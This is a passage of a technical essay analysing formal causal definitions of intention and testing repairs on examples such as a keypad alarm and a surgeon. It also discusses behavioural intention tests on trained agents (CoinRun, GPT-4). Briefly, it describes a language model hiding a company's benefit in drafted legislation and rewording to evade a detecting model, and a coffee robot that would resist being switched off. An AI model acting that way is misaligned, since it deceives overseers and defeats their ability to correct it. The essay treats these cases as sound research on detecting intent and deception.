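| Behaviour, without utility nodes | Blocked, unless relabelled | Blocked, unless relabelled | Settled if someone can produce one sign alone | Open |

If nothing in the model is random, using a single utility node gives the same results as the first repair, except that the agent also intends its total payoff. If the model includes randomness, fixing that node in some settings can still change which other effects count as intended.

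Vassend offers a more principled way to divide the payoff. The value of x given y is the value of the two together minus the value of y alone. Vassend's condition is that, once we know a variable's direct effects, its value does not depend on anything else except possibly its causes. The model must also include every effect that any two of its variables share. Total utility is then the sum of each variable's value given its direct effects. The resulting diagram has one value node for each term that is not always zero, with arrows into it from the variable and its direct effects.

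Suppose we measure the value to Bob of the payout or the car by setting everything else in his total payoff to zero. The payout's term is 10 × I, the car's is 0 and the fire's is −D, so we get back the two original utility nodes, with none for the car. The fire's node now also has arrows from I and C, the fire's direct effects, so the graphical criterion no longer excludes the car. But the node's value is still −D, so Bob still does not intend the loss of the car. The same rule automatically gives the student's grades and job separate nodes. If we may fix these nodes, she counts as intending to get the job, and we don't need to add a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

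But the condition alone does not exclude the cancelling pair. Vassend allows the value of a variable considered alone to differ from what it adds in combination with others. A modeller could say that the payout alone is worth 0 and the burnt car alone is worth 5. The fire's term must then be 10 × I − D − 5 × C to make up the difference from the total. The new value nodes are U1 and U2, and the condition is satisfied. Measuring separate values from the total payoff prevents this, but that is an additional rule.

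Vassend's theory also raises a question about the guarantee test. Vassend holds that when we set a variable by hand, we must reconsider the terms for its former causes, because they no longer influence it. The guarantee test cuts the same causal links but keeps the payoff unchanged. This matters for 10 × I × D − D but not for 10 × I − D. Once we guarantee the payout, the fire and the payout have no causal connection and share no effects. By Vassend's condition, their values should then add up, so the money could not be worth more after a fire than without one. That would settle the form of the payoff but not how much an unearned payout is worth to Bob.

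Evidence about Bob's behaviour could settle that amount more directly. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, we check whether the agent changes its policy when we fix certain effects, and the model need not contain utility nodes. If a clerk pays Bob by mistake and he stays at home, that is evidence for a payoff in which the money was enough for him. If somebody fills Alice's car with smoke without setting off the alarm and Bob still lights the fire, the smoke was not worth 20 to him. Such evidence cannot settle whether to model the insurance as one payment or two, because Bob would behave the same way under either model. Only the two-payment model lets us guarantee 9.5 of the money without the rest.

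## Effects that enter only because another was fixed

Padding gives the agent unusual payoffs or divides ordinary ones in an unusual way. But an effect that gave the agent no reason to act can also count as intended even when the payoff is a simple sum and every variable records an ordinary event. The guarantee test combines an alternative action with some of the chosen action's effects. This combination can do damage that neither action would do alone, and a second effect may then belong to the minimal set only because fixing it undoes that damage. The two main examples below, a keypad and an operation, are not from the papers.

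### A keypad and two doors

A courier enters a code, either 0 or 1, into a keypad, which opens the door with that number. An alarm sounds if the door that opens does not match the code. The parcel he has come for is behind door 1. Getting it is worth 10 to him, and so is the alarm staying silent. Let D be the code and X the number of the door that opens, and let O be 1 if the alarm stays silent and 0 if it sounds.

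- X = D
- O = 1 if X = D, and 0 otherwise
- payoff = 10 × X + 10 × O

| Code keyed | Fixed | Door that opens | Alarm | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1 | Silent | 20 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | Silent | 10 |
| 0 | Door 1 opens | 1 | Sounds | 10 |
| 0 | Alarm silent | 0 | Silent | 10 |
| 0 | Both | 1 | Silent | 20 |

The courier keys 1. The alarm would have been silent with either code, so the parcel is his only reason for preferring 1 to 0. But if he keys 0 and we guarantee that door 1 opens, he gets the parcel but the alarm sounds, because the door no longer matches the code. Keying 0 is as good as keying 1 only if we fix both the door and the silence, so {X, O} is minimal and he counts as intending the silence. This holds under both Definition 4.4 and Definition 6.

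The result does not depend on the tie at 20. If keying 1 lowers his utility by 1, it is worth 19, while keying 0 with both effects held fixed is still worth 20. The silence then counts as intended whenever it is worth more than 1 to him. The slack rule does not apply, because keying 0 also leaves the alarm silent until we hold the door fixed.

### The step that fails in the proof

The keypad model contradicts Corollary 8, according to which an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that is the same under every policy. The alarm is silent under both of the courier's policies. Ward and colleagues prove the corollary for models in which each variable has its own independent background factor, but we can make the keypad model meet that condition by adding factors that never affect anything.

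The mistake begins where the proof of Theorem 7, which links intention to actual causation, drops setting e from O's group if both policies give O the same value in e. This step assumes that fixing O would then have no effect. That is true if we fix O alone, but not if we also fix X, because fixing X changes O from the value it would have had under the alternative policy. In the keypad case, fixing X sets off an alarm, and fixing O turns it off.

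Theorem 7 itself still holds. Ward and colleagues adapt Halpern's definition of actual cause, which lets us hold some other variables, Z, at their actual values while we change the decision. Halpern includes Z to handle backup causes. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repeat, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. The bottle would have shattered either way, but her throw is a cause because the bottle would have stayed whole without it if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw.

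The proof of Theorem 7 takes Z to be empty. If we let Z contain X instead, the courier's code becomes an actual cause of the silence, since the alarm would have sounded if he had keyed 0 and door 1 had still opened. The same change repairs the proof in general:

1. Let Z contain every other variable that the minimal collection fixes in setting e.
2. Change the decision to the one the alternative policy would make in e, and hold Z at its values under the chosen policy.
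3. If O still had its original value, fixing it in e would change nothing, and we could drop e from its group. Minimality rules this out.
4. So O must change, which is what the definition of actual cause requires.

Corollary 8 cannot be repaired in this way. Its proof infers that no decision is an actual cause of O from the fact that no decision changes O, and this inference again covers only an empty Z. A weaker corollary follows from the repaired proof. An agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would stay the same under every decision, whichever other variables we held at their values under the chosen policy. This excludes the user who falls asleep with the app running, because holding other variables fixed would not change what the sleeping user does. The theorem on paths is also unaffected, although it does not exclude the silence in the keypad example, which lies on a path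 from the decision to the payoff.

The error weakens Ward and colleagues' case for preferring Definition 6 to Definition 4.8. The courier knows the alarm will be silent whichever code he enters, so Definition 6 can also select an outcome the agent had no influence over, though in fewer cases.

In Ward and colleagues' conference version, the two results are Theorem 10 and Corollary 11, and the proof sketch contains the same step. There seems to be no published erratum. Ward's doctoral thesis on deception in AI agents may contain a later correction. STAI CDT, a British doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI, dates the thesis to 2025 in its list *Theses*.

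### Jones, who knew about Black

An agent can plausibly intend an outcome that would have happened anyway, so it is not obvious that Definition 6 should be changed to make Corollary 8 true. Suppose that Jones, in Frankfurt's story, knows that Black will persuade him to shoot Smith if he does not use the poison. Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, using poison subtracts 1, and shooting subtracts 3 because he dislikes guns. Poisoning Smith is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Holding back is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because Jones would end up shooting him.

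If Jones holds back and we guarantee only that he does not shoot, Smith lives and Jones gets 0. If we guarantee only the death, Jones still shoots and gets 7. If we guarantee both, he gets 10. The set containing Smith's death and Jones not shooting is therefore minimal, so Jones intends Smith's death.

This agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict on the story, whereas Corollary 8 would imply that Jones does not intentionally cause the death. Most people would probably agree with their verdict, since Jones wanted Smith dead and poisoned him.

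The two cases are hard to tell apart formally. The courier and Jones each value an outcome that both options would bring about, and each chooses between the options for another reason. One difference is that Jones's poison produces the death, whereas the courier's code only leaves an existing silence undisturbed. Neither clause of the definition uses this distinction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a default action to measure praise, and a similar default for outcomes might separate the cases, but the modeller would have to choose that default.

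### An operation under anaesthetic

In the keypad case, the courier at least wants the extra effect. The same mechanism can make an agent intend an effect it dislikes, which cannot happen when payoffs are additive and effects do not interact.

A surgeon can operate under anaesthetic or send the patient home. The operation cures the patient, which is worth 50 to the surgeon, but the anaesthetic causes nausea, which subtracts 5, so operating is worth 45. The agony of an incision without anaesthetic would subtract 100. One variable records whether anyone makes the incision, another whether the patient is cured, and a third whether the patient feels nausea, agony or neither. The incision alone determines whether the patient is cured.

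| Fixed while the patient goes home | Cured? | Patient feels | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Neither | 0 |
| Incision | Yes | Agony | −50 |
| Nausea | No | Nausea | −5 |
| Incision and nausea | Yes | Nausea | 45 |
| Cure | Yes | Neither | 50 |

The cure alone is sufficient. But {incision, nausea} is also minimal, with the two values tied at 45, so the surgeon counts as intending the nausea. Under Definition 4.8 he also intends to bring it about, because nausea is the only value of the third variable that his action can produce. If the effort of operating lowers its value by 1, to 44, the set still passes, and without a tie.

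If we remove the incision variable and let the decision determine the cure directly, only {cure} is minimal and the nausea is unintended. The incision variable only passes on influence that was already in the model, yet including it adds an effect the agent dislikes to what the agent intends. The variable is reasonable to include, since the incision is the surgeon's means of curing the patient.

Holding the incision fixed while sending the patient home amounts to operating without anaesthetic, an option the surgeon never considered. Nausea is better than the agony of that operation, but worse than how the patient would feel if sent home without surgery. One could defend the verdict that the surgeon intended nausea by saying that the surgeon intended it *rather than* agony. But the comparison was supposed to be with sending the patient home, which would have caused no agony.

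The verdict also depends on using one variable for how the patient feels. If nausea and agony have separate variables, fixing the incision and the nausea leaves the agony in place, for a payoff of 50 − 5 − 100 = −55. Fixing the incision and the *absence* of agony gives 50, so that pair is minimal instead. The surgeon then no longer intends the nausea, but he does intend the patient not to be in agony, even though the patient would not have been in agony at home either. The silent alarm example has the same pattern, but the verdict is easier to accept here because surgeons use anaesthetic to spare patients agony.

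Agents do intend some effects that they dislike. Suppose we add a variable for whether the patient receives the anaesthetic, which determines the nausea and, together with the incision, the agony. Fixing both the incision and the anaesthetic while the patient goes home gives 45, and fixing only one of them is not enough. The surgeon therefore intends to give the anaesthetic, even though its only effect on a patient who is not having an operation would be nausea. That seems right, so a repair should not exclude every effect that the agent dislikes.

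### Counting only effects that differ

One repair requires every variable in a set to have different values under the chosen action and the alternative. The alarm is silent with either code, so {X, O} is no longer allowed. However, {X} is still not sufficient, because fixing the door alone sets off the alarm and leaves the courier with 10. If we may fix only chance variables, no permitted set is sufficient, and the definition implies that he does not intend to open the door, even though that was his only reason for keying 1.

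It is better to find the minimal sets as before and then discard any member that does not differ from what the alternative policy would produce. The courier then intends to open door 1 but not to keep the alarm silent. This makes Corollary 8 true by construction, because an outcome that is the same under every policy is always discarded.

The nausea remains, because the patient feels it after the operation and would not feel it at home. Comparing the two actions cannot show that the surgeon's set contains nausea only to prevent agony, because agony occurs under neither. In Jones's case, this repair discards the death, because Smith dies whether or not Jones poisons him, and leaves only Jones's intention not to shoot. Comparison with an option under which Smith would live, such as warning him, would restore the intention to kill, but Frankfurt designed the story so that Jones has no such option.

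### Holding everything else still

The second repair prevents fixed variables from affecting the others. When we test a set, we hold every variable outside the set at its value under the alternative and calculate the payoff. If the courier keys 0 and we fix X = 1, the alarm stays silent because it would be silent with code 0. The payoff is 20, so {X} is sufficient and the minimal set no longer includes the silence.

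In the surgeon example, fixing the incision no longer causes agony or cures the patient, so the payoff is 0. Fixing the nausea as well lowers it to −5. Fixing the cure still gives 50, so {cure} is the only minimal set. The nausea correctly counts as unintended, but the incision wrongly does too.

This repair excludes every effect that matters to the agent only through its consequences. That conflicts with Ashton's principle of consistency between means and ends, under which an agent that directly intends a result also directly intends any intermediate result it must bring about first. Ward and colleagues present the coffee robot as evidence that their definition satisfies this principle. The robot could skip any step in its plan, such as acquiring the beans, if that step were guaranteed. Under the repair, guaranteed beans would sit unused because the machine would stay off, so the robot would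 intend only to deliver the coffee. It would not intend to resist being switched off, even if resisting was necessary for the delivery. Similarly, the defendant in the English bribery case would intend to expose corruption but not to corrupt the mayor.

The repair also has some advantages. If Beckers's student does not study, guaranteeing her grades no longer gives her the job. Guaranteeing either one alone is then worth 10, and guaranteeing both is worth 20, more than the 19 she gets from studying. She therefore intends both, without an added variable for her sense of accomplishment. The plane owner who values the insurance money only after an explosion once again intends to collect it, because guaranteeing the explosion no longer guarantees the payout.

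It does not prevent padding, however, and makes one form of it easier. In the smoke and alarm example, Bob did not intend to fill Alice's car with smoke if the smoke set off the alarm, because the two values cancelled. If we hold the alarm at silent while fixing the smoke, the padded node is worth 20 and Bob intends the smoke.

### Holding only new values still

A compromise would let consequences follow, but hold a variable at its value under the alternative action if it would otherwise take a new value, one that neither action would have produced. A sounding alarm and a patient in agony are both new values, so the courier's alarm would stay silent and the surgeon's patient would feel neither nausea nor agony. The cure would still follow, because operating also produces it. Fixing the incision while the patient goes home then gives 50, so {incision} is minimal and the nausea is no longer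 included.

| Effect | Original test | Discard effects that do not differ | Hold everything else | Hold only new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 opens | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Alarm stays silent | Intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Incision | Intended | Intended | Not intended | Intended |
| Nausea | Intended | Intended | Not intended | Not intended |
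| Smith's death | Intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Student's job | Not intended | Not intended | Intended | Not intended |
| Smoke that sets off the car alarm | Not intended | Not intended | Intended | Not intended |

The compromise handles both the keypad and the operation, but it still doesn't count Smith's death as intended. It also stops counting the surgeon as intending to give the anaesthetic when the operation is compared with sending the patient home, because the incision is now sufficient without it. Adding an operation without anaesthetic to the reference set restores that intention, since only the anaesthetic makes the chosen operation better than that one.

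A more serious difficulty is that whether a value is new depends on how finely the modeller measures it. Suppose the model records how many days the patient takes to recover, not just whether the patient is cured. Recovery takes 10 days after an operation under anaesthetic and would take 11 days without anaesthetic. An 11-day recovery is a new value, so when we fix the incision alone, we have to hold the patient at "not cured", the value under the alternative. The incision is then worth nothing, and the surgeon no longer intends it. Rounding recovery times to the nearest week does not change this, because 10 days rounds to one week and 11 days to two. Rounding to the nearest month makes the two recovery times the same, and the surgeon intends the incision again.

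## Applying the clauses to trained agents

The examples so far specified what the agent valued and how it believed its actions worked. Training a neural network adjusts its numerical weights until it performs well, but does not provide an explicit payoff function or causal diagram. To apply the guarantee test, an observer therefore has to experiment instead of calculating, by making an effect certain and checking whether the network still acts the same way.

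### Intention defined by behaviour

Ward and colleagues represent the agent in such an experiment as a policy oracle. This is a function that takes a causal model, including any changes an experimenter has made to it, and returns the policy the agent would follow. By their Definition 13, the agent behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of O in setting e if there is a set Y containing O, with a group of settings for each variable, such that:

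- the agent follows a different policy once we fix each variable in Y in its own group of settings
- e belongs to the group of every variable in O
- no smaller collection of variables and settings changes the agent's policy

This version keeps the minimality clause but replaces the comparison of expected utilities with a change in behaviour. If a clerk pays Bob by mistake, we only need to observe whether Bob still lights the fire, without knowing how much he values the money.

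Definition 13 applies even to a thermostat, which behaviourally intends the room to be warm because it switches the heating on but would leave it off if the room were going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

Definition 13 agrees with Definition 6, which uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, under two assumptions (Theorem 14). The agent must maximise expected utility under every intervention, and it must choose one policy over another only if the chosen policy is strictly better. The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under the chosen policy does not change that policy's expected utility. If the agent switches to another policy when the outcomes are fixed, the new policy must therefore be at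 least as good as the original, which is the inequality in Definition 6. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes an alternative better, an agent that maximises expected utility will switch. If the alternative becomes only equally good, the agent still switches, by the second assumption.

Trained agents may not satisfy the second assumption. If lighting the fire had no downside for Bob, a guaranteed payout would make staying at home worth exactly as much as lighting it. Ordinary training doesn't force an agent to break such a tie by not acting, so an agent that would act even if the outcome were guaranteed may still have acted to bring it about.

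The theorem also depends on how we use the reference set, which Definition 13 does not mention. Daniel, the philanthropist, would change programmes if his schools were guaranteed but not if only his clinics were, so judged by his behaviour, he does not intend to support the clinics. Definition 6 counts them as intended if we apply it to one alternative at a time. The proof shows that guaranteeing both effects changes what he does, but not whether guaranteeing a smaller set of effects would too. The two definitions agree if the reference set contains every other policy and we require smaller sets of effects to fail against all of them. To test Daniel's reasons for giving anything, an observer would first have to withdraw programme 2.

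### A coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues' first demonstration uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is normally at the right end. Ward and colleagues rely on earlier experiments by di Langosco and others and by Shah and others, who found that an agent trained with the coin at the right end learns to go there and ignores the coin when it is somewhere else. An agent trained with coins in many different places learns to collect them.

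In the test, the experimenters put the coin directly in front of each agent. The first agent still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent no longer headed for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. "Policy" has to mean something like the agent's route here, because each network's weights stay the same wherever the coin is.

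They concede that they should also have checked sets of outcomes that include the coin, but say this is infeasible. The test of the first agent shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason. Suppose an agent values the coin and reaching the end at 6 each, and loses 1 by running there. Running is then worth 11, while staying put is worth 6 if one outcome is guaranteed and 12 if both are. The agent therefore intends both outcomes, even though it would still run if only the coin were guaranteed.

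The earlier finding that the first agent ignores coins in other places is better evidence against this explanation. An agent that valued the coin at 6 would accept a loss of 1 or 2 from a detour to get it. This evidence does not come from the guarantee test, because moving the coin off the agent's path makes it harder to get rather than guaranteed.

### Changing the prompt

The other demonstrations use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, so they do not show how current models would respond. Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as a description of the causal model and the reply as the policy. They say GPT-4 is arguably close to a robustly optimal policy oracle because it adapts to its prompt across many tasks, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far this holds. They guarantee an outcome by adding a statement to the prompt, and count the policy as changed if the meaning of the reply changes.

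In one dialogue, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on the way, GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin if he is not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make him seek medical help.

In another experiment, GPT-4 is told to make the user say "banana". When the user asks what to have for breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggests a banana in the question, GPT-4 agrees, but if the user suggests an apple, it still hints at the yellow fruit. The apple version is a control because it adds almost the same words to the prompt without achieving the goal. The result suggests that GPT-4 stopped hinting because the user had said the right word, not just because the question was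 longer.

In another version, the prompt says that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asks GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 writes that it must first get the user to say "monkey", and moves on to "banana" once the user does. It appears to be pursuing an intermediate goal, but a full test by Definition 13 would also start a conversation in which the user has already said "monkey" and compare GPT-4's first move. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the banana dialogues check the test against a known answer and do not uncover an unknown intention.

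Each demonstration compares individual replies. Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, so a stronger test would sample many replies under each version and compare how often each kind occurs.

Adding a sentence to a prompt differs from fixing a variable, and more samples would not solve this problem. Fixing a variable does not change its causes, but a model that reads about an ambulance can infer that somebody has called one and that the user is taking the symptoms seriously. The sentence also guarantees several outcomes at once, including the call, the arrival of professionals and supervision if the aspirin causes trouble. It acts like several variables merged into one, so the reply cannot show which outcome mattered.

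### A possible false attribution

Definition 13 gives a doubtful result in one of Ward and colleagues' dialogues. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a text that contains dangerous instructions, and it does. When the user repeats the request but adds that he already knows how to do what they describe, GPT-4 refuses. Because GPT-4 did not translate the text when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive application of the definition implies that it originally translated the text in order to give him that knowledge.

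They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, it may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They say that teaching the user may then have been intentional, but the second explanation does not establish this, because a model could translate a text to satisfy a request while merely foreseeing what the reader will learn.

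A better control would name the subject but say that the user knows nothing about it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal could not be due to the guarantee, because there would be none. If GPT-4 translated the text again, the user's prior knowledge would be a more plausible explanation for the earlier refusal. The banana test had a control of this kind, but the translation test did not.

### The price of a complete search

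For 20 candidate outcomes, a complete search requires 1,048,575 experiments, one for each non-empty set of outcomes. At one reply per second, testing each set once would take about 12 days, and testing each 100 times would take more than three years.

Minimality is easy to check when guaranteeing a single outcome changes what the agent does, because the only smaller set is the empty set, and guaranteeing nothing leaves the original situation in place. If the agent's behaviour does not change, the outcome may still belong to a larger minimal set, so testing outcomes one at a time can find intentions but cannot rule them out.

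If the agent welcomes all 20 outcomes, the payoffs add together and no outcome affects another, an observer can find a minimal set in 21 tests. The first test guarantees every outcome. Each later test withdraws one guarantee, which the observer restores if the agent returns to its original action. The search finds only one minimal set, and the order of the tests can determine which one. For the driver with the light car, withdrawing Nora's guarantee first leaves {Felix}, and withdrawing Felix's first leaves {Nora}, so either search misses one of his two intentions.

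### The intention quotient

Another approach is to name the event first and ask how hard the agent seemed to be trying to bring it about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do this for Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent moving between states, with probabilities that depend on its actions. For a given event, they calculate the probability P that the agent's policy will reach it, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve:

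scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if no permitted policy makes the event more likely than the agent's policy does, and 0 if none makes it less likely. The score for a sequence of states is an average of their quotients that gives more weight to states where the scope is larger.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They draw no conclusion unless the scope is at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 is then evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of at most 0.25 is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, because the car could do little to change the outcome. They therefore generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian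 caution, and compared three driving policies.

| Driving policy | Scenarios analysed | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Second | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

This method does not need the agent's utilities or a search through sets of effects, and it can distinguish a driver who could easily have avoided a collision from one who could not. But it does not reliably separate side effects from effects that gave the agent a reason to act. Suppose Bob's fire brings the payout with probability 0.8 and destroys Alice's car with probability 0.5. If his only alternative is to stay at home, lighting the fire maximises both probabilities, so both quotients are 1. The scopes are 0.8 and 0.5, so by the case study's thresholds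 there is evidence that he intended both effects, even if he did not care about the car.

Giving an agent more options can lower its quotient. If Bob could also have burned the car directly and with certainty, the highest probability of losing it would be 1, and his quotient for the car would fall to 0.5, which is inconclusive. The result therefore depends on which policies we permit, much as the formal definitions depend on the reference set. In the driving study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Such exclusions can lower the quotient by raising the lowest possible probability of a collision. For example, if a policy causes a collision with probability 0.6 and the highest possible probability is 0.8, raising the lowest from 0 to 0.4 reduces the quotient from 0.75 to 0.5.

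They claim to find only incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), uses the same two measures to analyse intention after an autonomous system has caused harm. The most serious risk in such an analysis is mistaking recklessness for intent. A car that drives too fast to save time may make a collision almost as likely as any of its available actions could, without having any reason to hit someone.

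### Deception as a research category

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* uses the 2023 definition of deception to decide which research projects need safeguards. A project falls within its scheme if the system under study deceives in this sense, which includes intentionally causing the target's decision. The paper then rates the project's risk on five dimensions. It describes the definition as useful because an evaluator can change a system's inputs and see whether its behaviour changes.

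One case study is Solly, an agent trained to play the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly is said to deceive because it selects bids that misrepresent its hand. A guarantee test would make the opponent's response certain and check whether Solly then bids differently.

Another case study comes closer to such a test. A language model drafts amendments to legislation that secretly benefit a company, and a second model tries to identify the company. The first model revises its wording if the second succeeds, but would not revise it if the second were certain to fail, so avoiding detection seems to be a reason for the final wording. However, the designers built this revision step into the system, so the behavior is evidence about the whole system and not necessarily about the first model.

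An approximate test of intention may be enough for screening research projects, because wrongly including a harmless project only means some extra time and paperwork for its researchers. Wrongly attributing intent in court could do someone much more harm.

### How much behaviour reveals about beliefs

An observer who cannot run the relevant experiment might try to predict its result from the agent's past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such data may reveal little. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer sees the decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the internal model.

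Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They give two possible internal models that match everything an observer could see during training. The models disagree about what would happen if a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at a certain level. Working through their equations gives these success rates:

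| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI should choose treatment 1 in training under either model. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, it should still choose treatment 1 under the first model but switch to treatment 0 under the second. Blood pressure does not depend on the treatment here, so the AI could not intend to affect it. But the guarantee test also depends on what an agent would do if something outside its control set a variable. An observer may not be able to determine this from past behaviour alone, even with unlimited data.

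The limits are not always this severe. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after such an intervention. Seeing the AI act competently in several altered environments narrows the possibilities further. This could make some of the million tests in a search for minimal sets unnecessary, because the agent's response when a few outcomes are guaranteed may show how it would respond when a larger combination is. But if the observer and the AI know only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

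The same is true if the AI pursues a substitute for the utility that the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. The first CoinRun agent's substitute goal was to reach the end of the level, which always earned it the coin during training. Its behavior in training was consistent with either goal, and the two could be told apart only when the coin was moved.

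Bellot and colleagues also say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model, changing a person's protected attribute, such as race or gender, would not change expected utility. If expected utility for the baseline group is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's behaviour is consistent with any change from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the baseline, this range includes 0, so behaviour alone can never prove that the AI intends to be unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so behaviour alone cannot show that the AI is close to fair. This use of "intends" concerns the AI's beliefs about a hypothetical change, not its reasons for acting, but the result shows that some questions about an AI's attitudes cannot be answered from its behaviour.

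### Agents that do not choose the best action

Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, objects to starting from optimal choice at all. He draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which he reads as arguing that we cannot reduce what someone intends to the foreseeable, rational, moral or optimal effects of an action. We have to discover why people act as they do before we can judge whether they chose well. In his view, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reverse this order by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

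His example is smoking, which he supposes always brings both pleasure and lung damage. Smokers would stop if cigarettes no longer gave them pleasure, but not if cigarettes no longer damaged their lungs, so they smoke for the pleasure, not the damage. This is the removal test, so it has the difficulties already described for Kamm's party and for the driver whom either neighbour could help.

The objection is stronger when a smoker acts against her own interests. Suppose the pleasure is worth 3 to her and the damage −8, so smoking is worth −5 and not smoking is worth 0. Not smoking is better even if we guarantee nothing, so the empty set is sufficient under Definitions 4.4 and 6. Under these definitions she intends nothing by smoking, although most people would say she smokes for pleasure.

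The clauses can imply that many trained agents intend nothing, because training seldom produces a perfect policy. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns an average reward of 0.97 when the best possible policy would earn 1. If the reference set includes the best policy, and smaller sets must fail against every alternative, then the algorithm intends nothing by this definition. Comparing the algorithm with one alternative at a time avoids this result, as long as at least one alternative is worse than its own policy.

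Definition 13 answers part of Compagno's objection because it does not compare utilities. The empty set can never pass, because guaranteeing nothing does not change behaviour. If the smoker would stop once she could get the same pleasure from something else, she behaviourally intends the pleasure, however bad smoking is for her. But if she would keep smoking out of habit, she does not count as intending the pleasure, even if she started smoking for it. An agent that maximised utility would have no such habits, so Theorem 14 does not cover this case.

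Compagno also holds that we can work out somebody's purpose only by relying on shared practices. We know why a person turns on a stove because we know what stoves are for. Shared practices are a less reliable guide to the purposes of trained agents. Anyone who knows what coins are for in video games would assume that the first CoinRun agent was running to collect one.
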